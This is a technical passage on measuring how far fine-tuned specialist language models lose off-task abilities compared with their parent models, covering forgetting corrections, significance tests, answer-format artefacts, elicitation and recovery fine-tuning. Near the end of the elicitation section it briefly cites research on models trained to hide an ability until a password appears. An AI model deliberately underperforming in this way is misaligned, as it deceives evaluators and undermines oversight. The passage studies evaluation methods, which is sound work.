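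| SmolLM2-360M | 25.4 | 24.8 | 56.4 | 47.4 |

The training lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU score by 6.6 points, but SmolLM2-360M's hardly fell. As Gollapudi and colleagues point out, SmolLM2-360M was already at the guessing level before the training, so MMLU could not show whether it lost any exam knowledge. On HellaSwag, where SmolLM2-360M started well above guessing, both models lost 9.0 points.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the losses to training on a single objective without general-purpose or instruction data. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparison model with such data. They also ran only these two tests, which do not measure whether the models could still write or follow instructions.

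Leaked questions are harder to spot. If a test's questions and answers were in the parent's training data, the parent may have memorised them. Suppose it memorised 200 of 1,000 chemistry questions and gets all of those right, along with 60 percent of the other 800. Its score is 68 percent. A specialist that has forgotten the memorised answers but is just as good at chemistry scores 60 percent, so the 8-point drop doesn't reflect any loss of chemistry ability. A leak into the specialist's fine-tuning data can raise its score and hide a real loss.

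Burden and colleagues recommend updating test sets regularly and including reworded versions of the questions. In the example above, rewording would help if the parent had memorised the exact text, because its score on the 200 leaked questions would drop while the specialist's would stay about the same. A tester can also compare the two models on only the questions that ADeLe's scale rates as highly unusual, if there are enough of them, since a question that resembles nothing on the internet or in textbooks is less likely to have leaked.

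### How many questions are enough

If a test has too few questions, chance can make a model appear to have lost ability or hide a real loss. The smallest task in the ADeLe battery, on medical diagnosis, has 14 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by about 7 percentage points.

The number of questions needed depends on whether both models answer the same ones. If each model gets a separate random set, each set needs about 3,800 questions to give the tester an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 67 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

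Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. What matters is the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right. Call this share d, and the change in accuracy to be detected δ. The number of questions needed is then approximately

n = 7.84 × d / δ²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the figure that corresponds to those two error rates. If the specialist gets wrong 8 percent of the questions that the parent got right, counted as a share of the whole test, and gets right another 5 percent that the parent got wrong, then d is 0.13 and δ is 0.03. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.13 / 0.0009, or about 1,130 questions. If the shares are 13 and 10 percent, the change is still 3 points but the test needs about 2,000.

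| Change to detect | Questions needed if d = 0.13 | Questions needed if d = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 410 | 720 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 10,200 | 18,000 |

A pilot with a few hundred questions gives a rough value for d. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions share one reading passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the test needs more questions than the table shows.

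These numbers apply to each subject the tester wants to score separately. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which is plenty for an overall score, but only about 250 per subject on average. With d at 0.13, a test of that size can reliably detect only changes of 6 points or more. Testing many subjects also produces false alarms. Even if fine-tuning has changed nothing, a tester who checks all 57 subjects at the 5 percent level should expect about three significant differences. Grouping related subjects before seeing the results, for example into natural sciences and humanities, reduces both problems.

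### Matching the tests to the parent

Whether a test can show a loss depends on the parent model. MMLU is too hard for SmolLM2-360M but suits the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, which scored 71.6 percent before it was trained on German law. The strongest current models score too close to the top for MMLU to be much use.

ADeLe has less room to measure strong models than it once did. In the 2025 results, o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 84 percent of the battery correctly. Burden and colleagues calculate its average ability across their four domains as 5.3. That is above the level where the rubrics stop distinguishing between questions, so the figure depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. A specialist made from a stronger parent could lose some ability at the top of the range without the battery showing it.

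Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for questions rated 5 or above, and suggest adding material from harder benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. They made that suggestion in March 2025, and a benchmark that was hard then may no longer be hard for a frontier model in late 2026. Any published list of unsaturated tests will soon have the same problem.

A more dependable check is to run the parent on about 200 questions from each candidate test. On a four-option test, a change in ability has the most room to show when the parent scores around 62 percent, halfway between guessing and perfect. Scores between about 40 and 90 percent are usually workable. Outside that range, the tester should look for an easier or harder test of the same ability and, if none exists, report that the ability could not be measured.

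The tester should use the pilot to choose whole tests or difficulty levels, never individual questions. If the final test contains only questions that the parent got right in the pilot, the parent will score at or near 100 percent and the specialist will almost inevitably look worse.

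## Calculating how far the specialist differs from its parent

The change in average score between a parent and its specialist can hide large differences in which questions each answers correctly. Suppose the parent gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. The specialist gets 150 of those wrong but correctly answers 150 that the parent missed. Both models score 70 percent, although their results differ on 300 questions.

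The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder changed in a similar way. After correcting for guessing, Harmon and colleagues found that it had lost 7.6 percent of the questions and gained 6.2 percent, a net loss of only 1.4 points. They argue that testers should count losses and gains separately, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. This is convincing for facts, but for a skill such as long addition, one question is about as good as another, so the net change is closer to what the tester wants to know.

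### Counting losses and gains

Harmon and colleagues use two measures. Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that the parent gets right and the specialist gets wrong. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that the parent gets wrong and the specialist gets right. The change in accuracy is BT − F.

A small study with published counts shows how the calculation works. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained two models to plan how to use a fixed set of industrial software tools without seeing the tools' descriptions. They used QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a quantised model.

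Shemla and colleagues tested what else the models could still do by asking them 100 multiple-choice questions before and after training. Forty questions came from five MMLU subjects, 30 from ARC-Challenge and 30 from HellaSwag. The models reasoned step by step in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third model graded their final answers.

Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 84 to 67 percent. It lost 21 questions and gained 4, which fixes the other two counts:

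| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 63 | 21 |
| Parent wrong | 4 | 12 |

So F is 21 percent, BT is 4 percent and the change in accuracy is −17 points.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of those 21 losses may be questions that the parent answered correctly by chance and the specialist did not. These count as losses even though no knowledge was lost. If both models answered yes-or-no questions at random, 25 percent of the questions would count as forgotten on average.

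The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses among the k options with equal probability. Wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as correct ones, so a model with accuracy a has guessed correctly on (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. For Gemma before training, with four options, this is 0.16/3, or about 5 of the 100 questions.

A chance loss needs a lucky guess by the parent and a wrong answer from the specialist. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two rates, and the same product serves for chance gains:

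F_chance = BT_chance = (1 − a_parent)(1 − a_specialist) / (k − 1)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

BT_true = max(BT − BT_chance, 0)

They also calculate a ceiling, which is the share of questions that the parent really knew and could therefore forget:

F_max = max((k × a_parent − 1) / (k − 1), 0)

If all 100 questions have four options, Gemma's chance forgetting is 0.16 × 0.33 / 3, or about 1.8 points. Corrected forgetting is therefore 19.2 points out of a possible 78.7, and corrected backward transfer is 2.2 points. The net change is still −17 points, because the correction subtracts the same amount from forgetting and backward transfer.

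Anyone quoting a corrected figure should recompute it first. Harmon and colleagues give the example of a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent and raw forgetting is 10 percent. They put corrected forgetting at about 6 percent, but their formula gives a chance term of 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2 points, so corrected forgetting should be 8 percent. The raw figure is also right only if the specialist gained no questions that its parent got wrong, since a gain of 5 percent would mean it had lost 15 percent.

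### Two assumptions behind the correction

Harmon and colleagues state that they assume a model guesses evenly among the options when it can't work out the answer, and that guesses before and after training are independent. Neither assumption is quite true. A model may rule out two options and guess between the others, or favor a wrong option that looks plausible. In the tool-planning study, a model that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer would be wrong without having guessed.

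Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because the formula applies the specialist's overall error rate to questions the parent had to guess, which are probably harder than average for both models. Gemma's counts support this, since the specialist was wrong on 33 percent of all questions but on 75 percent (12 of 16) of those the parent had missed. If that higher rate also applies to the parent's 5.3 lucky guesses, about 4 of the losses are due to chance, and corrected forgetting is 17 points instead of 19.2.

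The gains look even weaker, because the specialist got 4 of those 16 questions right, which is the average score from guessing among four options. Sixteen questions are too few to be conclusive, but the published formula probably subtracts too little when parent and specialist tend to fail on the same questions.

Both versions of the correction can also underestimate the loss, because they don't count answers that the specialist has forgotten but guesses correctly. Applying the ceiling formula to the specialist's own score avoids this problem. By this estimate, Gemma could answer 78.7 percent of the questions without guessing before training and 56.0 percent afterwards, a fall of 22.7 points.

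### Retention

Shemla and colleagues summarise their result as retention, the specialist's score divided by the parent's. For Gemma this is 67/84, or 80 percent. The weakness of the measure is that a model which had forgotten everything would still score about 25 percent by guessing, and so appear to retain 30 percent. Subtracting the guessing score from both figures removes the problem:

retention = (a_specialist − 1/k) / (a_parent − 1/k)

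For Gemma, this gives (67 − 25)/(84 − 25), or 71 percent. Dividing the two knowledge estimates, 56.0 by 78.7, gives the same result.

The correction matters more when scores are low. The study's other model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 75 to 46 percent, so its raw retention is 61 percent and its corrected retention is 42 percent. On the HellaSwag questions alone, it fell from 50 to 27 percent. Its corrected retention there is 8 percent, while the raw figure of 54 percent makes it look as if half the ability had survived.

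Corrected retention becomes unstable if the parent itself scored close to chance. On a test where guessing scores 25 percent, a parent at 27 percent and a specialist at 26 give a retention of 50 percent, though their scores differ by only one point. The tester should leave the figure out in such cases.

The choice of parent score also affects the result. Shemla and colleagues tested the parent model, Gemma, and got 84 percent with 16-bit weights and 87 percent with 8-bit weights. They trained the specialist with 8-bit weights. If they also tested it with 8-bit weights, 87 percent is the fairer baseline, and corrected retention falls from 71 to 68 percent.

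### Could the difference be chance?

A paired significance test calculates how often a difference this large would arise if fine-tuning had made the model neither better nor worse on questions of this kind. Only the questions that exactly one model got right matter, as in the earlier sample-size formula. Under that assumption, each of these questions is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

Gemma has 25 such questions, 21 of them losses. The chance of 21 or more heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin is 15,276/33,554,432, or about 0.0005. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.001. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

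A two-sided test, which doubles the one-sided p-value, suits a specialist better because fine-tuning can raise off-task scores as well as lower them. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the one-sided test because they are testing only for deterioration after a model has been made cheaper to run.

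The test can sometimes be conclusive even when the numbers of losses and gains aren't reported. For Qwen3-4B, Shemla and colleagues report only the scores, 75 for the parent and 46 for the specialist. The losses must exceed the gains by 29, and the gains can't exceed the 25 questions that the parent missed. The least favourable split is therefore 54 losses and 25 gains, which still gives a p-value of about 0.002.

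The same reasoning weakens another of the study's conclusions. Shemla and colleagues also trained Gemma with a smaller LoRA module. This version scored 69 percent instead of 67, which they interpreted as a trade-off between planning quality and retained ability. The trade-off may be real, but the result on these 100 questions isn't evidence for it, because a difference of two questions can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.5, whatever the underlying counts.

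### How large the loss might be

A p-value says little about size. Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the computation in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and measured a fall in accuracy of 0.79 percent, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They had enough questions to be nearly certain of a very small loss. An interval is more informative, and its standard error also comes from the losses and gains:

standard error = √[(F + BT − (F − BT)²) / N]

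For Gemma, this standard error is √[(0.25 − 0.0289)/100], or 4.7 points, which gives a 95 percent interval for the loss of about 8 to 26 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 6.0 points and an interval of 5 to 29. The difference between the two standard errors is often larger. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, with accuracy near 50 percent and disagreement on a tenth of the questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2.

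With only 100 questions, even the paired interval is rough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual normal-curve formulas tend to produce error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The formulas are least accurate for small counts. For Gemma's 4 gains in 100, the usual formula gives an interval of 0.2 to 7.8 percent, while an exact binomial calculation gives 1.1 to 9.9 percent.

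### Answers that change by themselves

A model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next without any training in between. Kübler and colleagues point out that its answers may differ across hardware, or when the server processes its request alongside others, even with random word choice turned off. With random word choice turned on, the effect can be large. Suppose a parent answers 80 percent of questions the same way every time and gets the other 20 percent right half the time. Across two runs, it will appear to forget 5 percent of the questions and gain another 5 percent.

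This noise doesn't invalidate McNemar's test, because it produces losses and gains equally often. But it inflates F and BT, and the correction for guessing removes only part of the inflation. The simplest check is to run the parent twice and report the apparent forgetting between the two runs. If that is 5 percent, and the specialist's forgetting relative to the parent is 6 percent, noise can explain most of the specialist's result.

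Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation among a model's answers to the same question usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference between a typical pair of models is 11 points with unpaired scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over repeated runs. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty from having only 164 problems.

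None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs. Shemla and colleagues mostly trained each version once, and two Gemma runs with the same settings scored 3.60 and 3.88 out of 5 on planning. The p-value of 0.001 is therefore evidence that one specialist got worse, but a second one trained the same way might have declined by a different amount.

### Distance between capability profiles

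Item counts depend heavily on which questions are in the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing ability levels instead, using the four broad abilities and the ADeLe scales described in the previous section. To turn the differences into one number, they suggest either the L1 distance, which is the sum of their absolute values, or the maximum distance, which is the largest of them.

Here is an invented example for a contract assistant:

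| Ability | Parent | Specialist | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

The L1 distance is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5 and the maximum distance is 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it reflects every ability and adds up over successive changes, as long as no ability reverses direction. If one round of fine-tuning lowers reasoning by 0.5 and the next lowers abstraction by 0.5, the L1 distance from the parent is 1.0, but the maximum distance is still 0.5.

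L1 also adds up measurement errors, a drawback they don't discuss. If each of the four differences has a standard error of 0.1, an unchanged model will show an L1 distance of about 0.3 on average. A tester should measure the parent's distance from itself before interpreting a small value.

### Agreement on individual answers

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). It measures how similarly two models answer the same questions, after adjusting for the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance. Two unrelated models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike.

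CAPA builds on an older measure, error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For Gemma, parent and specialist were both right or both wrong on 75 of 100 questions. Two independent models with the same accuracies, 84 and 67 percent, would be expected to agree in this way on 0.84 × 0.67 + 0.16 × 0.33, or 61.6 percent, of questions. Error consistency is therefore (0.75 − 0.616)/(1 − 0.616), or 0.35. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement.

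CAPA keeps this form but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. Where possible, it also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just the model's final choice. If those probabilities aren't available, the tester gives the chosen option a probability of 1.

Suppose the two versions of Gemma chose the same option on 8 of the 12 questions they both got wrong. Observed agreement is then 63 + 8 = 71 percent. Expected agreement is 0.84 × 0.67 + 0.16 × 0.33 / 3, or 58 percent. The second term is divided by 3 because independent models that both answer wrongly would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. CAPA is (0.71 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.31.

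With probabilities, observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Even two identical models can therefore have a low CAPA. If a parent gives the right option 70 percent on every question and each of the three others 10 percent, its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. Its expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Real models will score higher than this because their confidence varies from question to question, but a low value may still reflect a parent that spreads its probability across several options. The tester again needs the parent's score against itself for comparison.

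CAPA and profile distance can give opposite results. If, at every difficulty level, a specialist fails 20 questions that its parent answered correctly and correctly answers 20 that its parent failed, its profile stays the same but CAPA falls. If it answers exactly as the parent did up to level 3 and does much better at level 4, CAPA may remain high while the profile shifts. Pacchiardi and colleagues lean towards the profile because the legal category they are concerned with depends on competence across many tasks.

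### Why a large distance does not mean a narrow model

Both measures were designed to show whether a model has changed, and they treat gains and losses alike. If every sign in the contract assistant's profile were reversed, so that reasoning rose by 0.9, the L1 distance would still be 1.5. CAPA treats the two models symmetrically, so Gemma's value would be the same if training had raised its score from 67 to 84. A specialist can therefore be far from its parent because it has become broader.

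A short distance between a specialist and its parent does not show that the specialist has broad abilities, since the parent may have been able to do very little itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider thresholds a policy choice and set none for either measure. They also say that they did not study when a model stops being general-purpose.

For an off-task footprint, a tester should report the level that each model reached, the signed difference between them, and the losses and gains separately, all with intervals. On the tool-planning study's 100 questions, Gemma's results would look like this:

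| Figure | Estimate (%) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's score | 84 | 75 to 91 |
| Specialist's score | 67 | 57 to 76 |
| Signed difference (points) | −17 | −26 to −8 |
| Questions lost | 21 | 13 to 30 |
| Questions gained | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Retention, corrected for guessing | 71 | 57 to 86 |

The specialist is clearly worse than its parent on these questions and clearly better than guessing. But 100 questions are too few to show precisely how much of the parent's margin over guessing it kept. The results are about equally consistent with just over half and with six-sevenths.

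## Ruling out false losses caused by answer format, prompts or missing tools

A scorer can mark a specialist wrong on a question it answered correctly, which inflates the count of lost questions. Harmon and colleagues found that a code-trained model, asked in a plain chat format who was president of the United States, might answer and then write code, often with further answers embedded in it. A program looking for one final answer can then pick up the wrong text or nothing. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the apparent forgetting was much smaller.

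A specialist may score low outside its task because it has lost the ability, or because it answers in a form the scorer can't read, treats the question as an instance of its usual task, reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning, or lacks a tool the question requires.

### What unreadable answers can do to a score

*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) includes a small pilot in which answer format had a large effect. The pilot used 100 questions, half from ARC-Challenge and half from MMLU, to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and an automatic scorer tried to read it.

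| | Parent | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the scorer could read | 80 | 53 |
| Correct answers among those | 59 | 40 |
| Score if unread answers count as wrong (%) | 59 | 40 |
| Accuracy on the answers it could read (%) | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Score if every unread answer were right (%) | 79 | 87 |

Accuracy falls by 19 points if answers the scorer couldn't read count as wrong, but rises by 1.7 points if they are excluded. *Same Answer, New Box* concludes that the scorer could read far fewer answers and that the model lost no capability. The drop in readable answers is clear, but the pilot is too small to rule out a loss of capability. The 1.7-point gain compares accuracy on different sets of questions, and a model may format its answers better on the ones it finds easy. Even ignoring that, the gain has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Someone would have to read the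 47 unread answers to find out whether the model lost capability.

Format can also create false gains. *Same Answer, New Box* found that RL training made the Qwen models it examined more likely to put their answers where the scorer checks for them. A specialist trained this way may score higher on chemistry questions without having improved at chemistry, because the scorer detects more of its correct answers.

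### When the specialist treats everything as its own task

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate carbohydrates, fat, protein and energy. A resulting specialist gave a carbohydrate value for the input "Hello, world!". Tang and colleagues then put general requests unrelated to food into the nutrition prompt. On average, the parent models recognised 98.8 percent of these requests as unrelated to food, while the specialists recognised only 22.6 percent.

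This shows how the specialists behave with the nutrition prompt, which asks for a nutrition estimate. They may still be able to carry out general requests, and a tester would have to send the same requests without the prompt to find out.

The same specialists nearly stopped replying in the user's language. For meal descriptions in languages other than English, the share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3 to 1.9 percent, but the average error also fell, from 85.6 to 59.6. The specialists must still have been able to use much of the information in the descriptions, so a test that scored only the language of the reply would have badly underestimated their ability to handle other languages.

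Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave an early account of this kind of failure in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They propose that a model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning skews this inference without erasing the model's other abilities. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite this work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

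A formula that Tang and colleagues use for a related purpose makes the idea precise:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, domain) × P(domain | prompt)

The sum is over the domains the model could assign the prompt to. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of chemistry questions right when it treats them as chemistry and none when it treats them as contract work. If the parent treats 95 percent of them as chemistry, it scores 76 percent. If fine-tuning cuts that share to 30 percent, the score falls to 24 percent, even though the model still gets 80 percent right when it treats them as chemistry. A clearer prompt that raises the share to 90 percent brings the score back to 72 percent.

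Real fine-tuning can change both parts of the formula. If the model's accuracy on questions it treats as chemistry had also fallen, to 60 percent, the same clearer prompt would give only 54 percent.

Later experiments support the distinction between losing an ability and losing access to it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. But even after the new training had ended, briefly retraining the model on half of the old questions allowed it to answer about 96 percent of the other half. The retraining set didn't contain those answers, so the model must have kept them.

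Palit and colleagues found that such a collapse can partly reverse while training continues on new facts alone. In their simplified model, training on new facts pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the kind of answer that the new facts have. Even at the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among answers of the old kind for most old facts. It then lost individual facts more slowly, and these losses were lasting. Both studies rely mainly on invented biographies, which make it easy to check what a model knows but may be a poor guide to skills such as programming.

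Models that handle images as well as text provide similar evidence. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that training such a model to count objects could also make it more likely to produce numbers when describing a picture. The larger this shift, the more the model's performance fell on unrelated tests. Some of the losses disappeared after training on a different specialized task.

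### Reading failures and fixing the set-up

The easiest check is to read some failed responses before changing anything. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends establishing a baseline, running a pilot, finding and fixing egregious failures, and then trying every prompting technique that might help. The institute also studies transcripts in its tests of AI agents, as *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes.

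Suppose a tester reads 30 randomly chosen failures and finds that 12 contain a correct answer in the wrong format. The estimated share of such false failures is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 59 percent. A tester who knows the right answer may be too generous, however. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that wrongly treating failures as spurious can lead to an overestimate of a model's capabilities. Mixing in failures from the parent model and hiding the model names makes it harder for the tester to favour the specialist.

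The tester should next restore the parent's chat template, the fixed set of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its reply should begin. A jump in the score means the original set-up was at fault, but even without one, the template may still be wrong, because the developer may have trained the specialist with a different one. A specialist made from a raw model, like the code-trained one in the president example, may never have learned any template. The developer's documentation should specify the right template, and a tester without it can try a few dozen questions with the parent's template and with none.

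Loosening the answer extraction takes almost no extra work, because the tester can rescore the saved responses. Harmon and colleagues found that some code-reasoning models answered with the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers, and that others put the answer inside Python code. A jump in the score after accepting these forms shows that the specialist had given right answers that were marked wrong.

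A loose scorer can introduce its own errors. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes one that ignored the line where the prompt had asked for the answer and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took the last option in the explanation instead. This penalised wordy models and gave a fine-tuned one a false advantage of 29.8 points. The fix was to look for the requested line first. A tester should do the same, use looser rules only when that line is missing, and report how often that happens.

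Testers should also check that the scorer searches for the right text. In the *Same Answer, New Box* pilot, it searched only for the letters A to D on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, and could extract an answer from just 6 percent of the parent's responses. Tang and colleagues report that specialists trained on English mathematics fell from 90.6 to 50.2 percent on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. These scores measure how often the models used the right language's word for "answer", so the drop does not show that they lost mathematical ability.

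Another option is to have a second model judge whether the response is correct. This also allows open-ended questions, which are harder to grade than multiple choice. They give a much more complete picture of a model's capabilities, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI*. Tang and colleagues used such a judge for CoQA, a test of answering questions during a conversation. The average score of eight coding specialists still fell from 95.9 percent to 62.2 percent. Rigid answer extraction can't explain a loss that size, but a habit of treating every question as a coding problem might.

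### Worked examples and room to reason

Adding worked examples to the prompt shows the specialized model what kind of answer the tester wants. If three solved history questions raise its chemistry score from 30 to 60 percent, it almost certainly knew the chemistry already, because the examples contained none. If the examples were chemistry questions, some of the gain might come from chemistry the model learned from them.

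For this reason, Harmon and colleagues suggest studying examples that show only the format of the question and answer. They also warn that examples can bias tests of truthfulness or safety, which are meant to measure a model's default behaviour.

The tester can then let the specialist reason before it answers. If its score jumps, it can work out answers that it can't give immediately. For example, a model may get 17 × 24 wrong when it has to reply at once but right when it can write out the steps. The higher score doesn't show that the model can do the task without reasoning first, and a service that limits replies to one sentence may never leave room for that reasoning.

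A response length limit that is too low can hide a model's ability, especially if the model was trained to write long chains of reasoning. Tang and colleagues allowed a total of 32,768 tokens for the prompt and response on most tests because many of their specialists were trained on long reasoning examples. The tool-planning study allowed only 512 tokens for the response. Testers should report how many responses hit the limit.

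### Several tries and extra tools

Allowing several tries shows whether a specialist can still do something occasionally. If it has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. On programming problems with thorough hidden tests, a single success is good evidence that some ability remains, because random code almost never passes.

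On multiple-choice questions, the same method mostly rewards guessing. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 25 percent chance of being right in one try, a 68 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries, and a 94 percent chance in ten. Taking the model's most frequent answer avoids this, because random guessing still scores about 25 percent.

Allowing many tries also hides differences in reliability. If the parent solves each programming problem half the time and the specialist a tenth of the time, both have a more than 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. A user who asks only once is still five times as likely to get a correct solution from the parent. The tester should therefore report the single-try score as well.

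Supplying tools usually takes the most work, because someone has to connect them and check that the model uses them properly. It matters most for a specialist trained to rely on them. Such a model might answer a factual question with a search request and stop, which a scorer would mark wrong. If connecting the search tool raises the score, the specialist can search for the information it needs and use the result, but the facts may come entirely from the search engine.

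Tang and colleagues propose an extreme method, in which the parent model receives the specialist's response and writes the final answer. Averaged over their tests, this brings scores for general abilities to within 2.2 points of the parent's. The method may be a good way to build a product, but it doesn't show what the specialist has kept, because much of the performance comes from the parent.

### The same effort for the parent

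The parent model needs the same elicitation effort as the specialist, because better elicitation will often raise its score too. According to the AI Security Institute, research has found that elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would. A gain that large could easily outweigh the effect of fine-tuning.

Suppose a tester has a plain prompt and an improved one, with these invented results:

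| Prompt | Parent (%) | Specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 55 |
| Improved | 78 | 72 |

The specialist scores 15 points below its parent when both get the plain prompt (55 against 70) and 6 points below when both get the improved prompt (72 against 78). If the tester improves only the specialist's prompt, the specialist appears to be 2 points better than its parent (72 against 70). If the tester improves only the parent's, the specialist appears to be 23 points worse (55 against 78). A company could therefore make its specialist appear to have lost nothing, or appear narrow, by choosing which model's prompt to improve.

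A fair comparison may need different prompts for each model. A raw parent may need worked examples to produce a readable answer, while an instruction-tuned specialist may need its chat template. The fair approach is to try the same number of prompts on each model, use the one that suits it best, and allow both models the same examples, response length, number of tries and tools.

Harmon and colleagues mostly follow this principle, with one exception, described in a footnote. On MMLU, the raw models answered from worked examples without reasoning first, while the standard set-up for the other models allowed step-by-step reasoning. This difference may account for part of the gains of about 14 to 22 points in mathematics after instruction tuning, because that category includes several MMLU subjects.

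Choosing the highest-scoring prompt also inflates a model's score by chance. If ten prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will score about 3 points above the average. A tester who tries ten prompts on the specialist and one on the parent can therefore hide a real 3-point loss without finding a better prompt. To avoid this, testers should choose each model's prompt using questions that are not in the final test, then run the final test once.

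METR (2024) suggests that its elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. METR wrote them for tests of dangerous abilities, where the main worry is underestimating a model. Someone comparing a specialist with its parent has to worry as much about overestimating either model as about underestimating it.

If the specialist still fails after all these checks and the parent succeeds, the evidence of a real loss is much stronger than after one plain prompt. It still isn't conclusive, because no tester can try every prompt. *The Elicitation Game*, for instance, describes models trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password.

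## Using short further training to test whether an ability is gone

When a specialist still fails an off-task test after better prompts, worked examples and more careful scoring, a tester with enough access can fine-tune a copy on a small amount of data and test it again. The tester then repeats this with more data, starting again from the original specialist. A jump in scores after little training suggests that the ability was still in the model, while a slow climb as training increases looks more like a model learning the task for the first time.

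### The recovered share

To compare results across tests, the tester can calculate how much of the lost score came back:

recovered share = (score after training − score before) / (parent's score − score before)

Suppose a contract assistant gets 30 percent on a chemistry test and its parent model gets 70 percent. After training on 50 examples, the assistant gets 60 percent, so the recovered share is (60 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 75 percent. Correcting all three scores for guessing would not change the share, because the correction multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

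The recovered share becomes erratic when the specialist had lost little. If the parent gets 70 percent and the specialist 68, a one-point rise counts as a 50 percent recovery, though it could easily be due to chance. The share can also exceed 100 percent, since training may raise the specialist's score above the parent's original score. Giving the parent the same training and using its new score in the formula makes the comparison fairer. If the 50 chemistry examples raise the parent from 70 to 72 percent, the assistant's recovered share falls to 30/42, or 71 percent.

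The tester should record both the number of different examples and the number of times the model trains on them. Training on 100 examples 100 times takes about as much computing as training on 10,000 similar ones once, but the two runs may have quite different effects.

### Tool calling in a theorem prover

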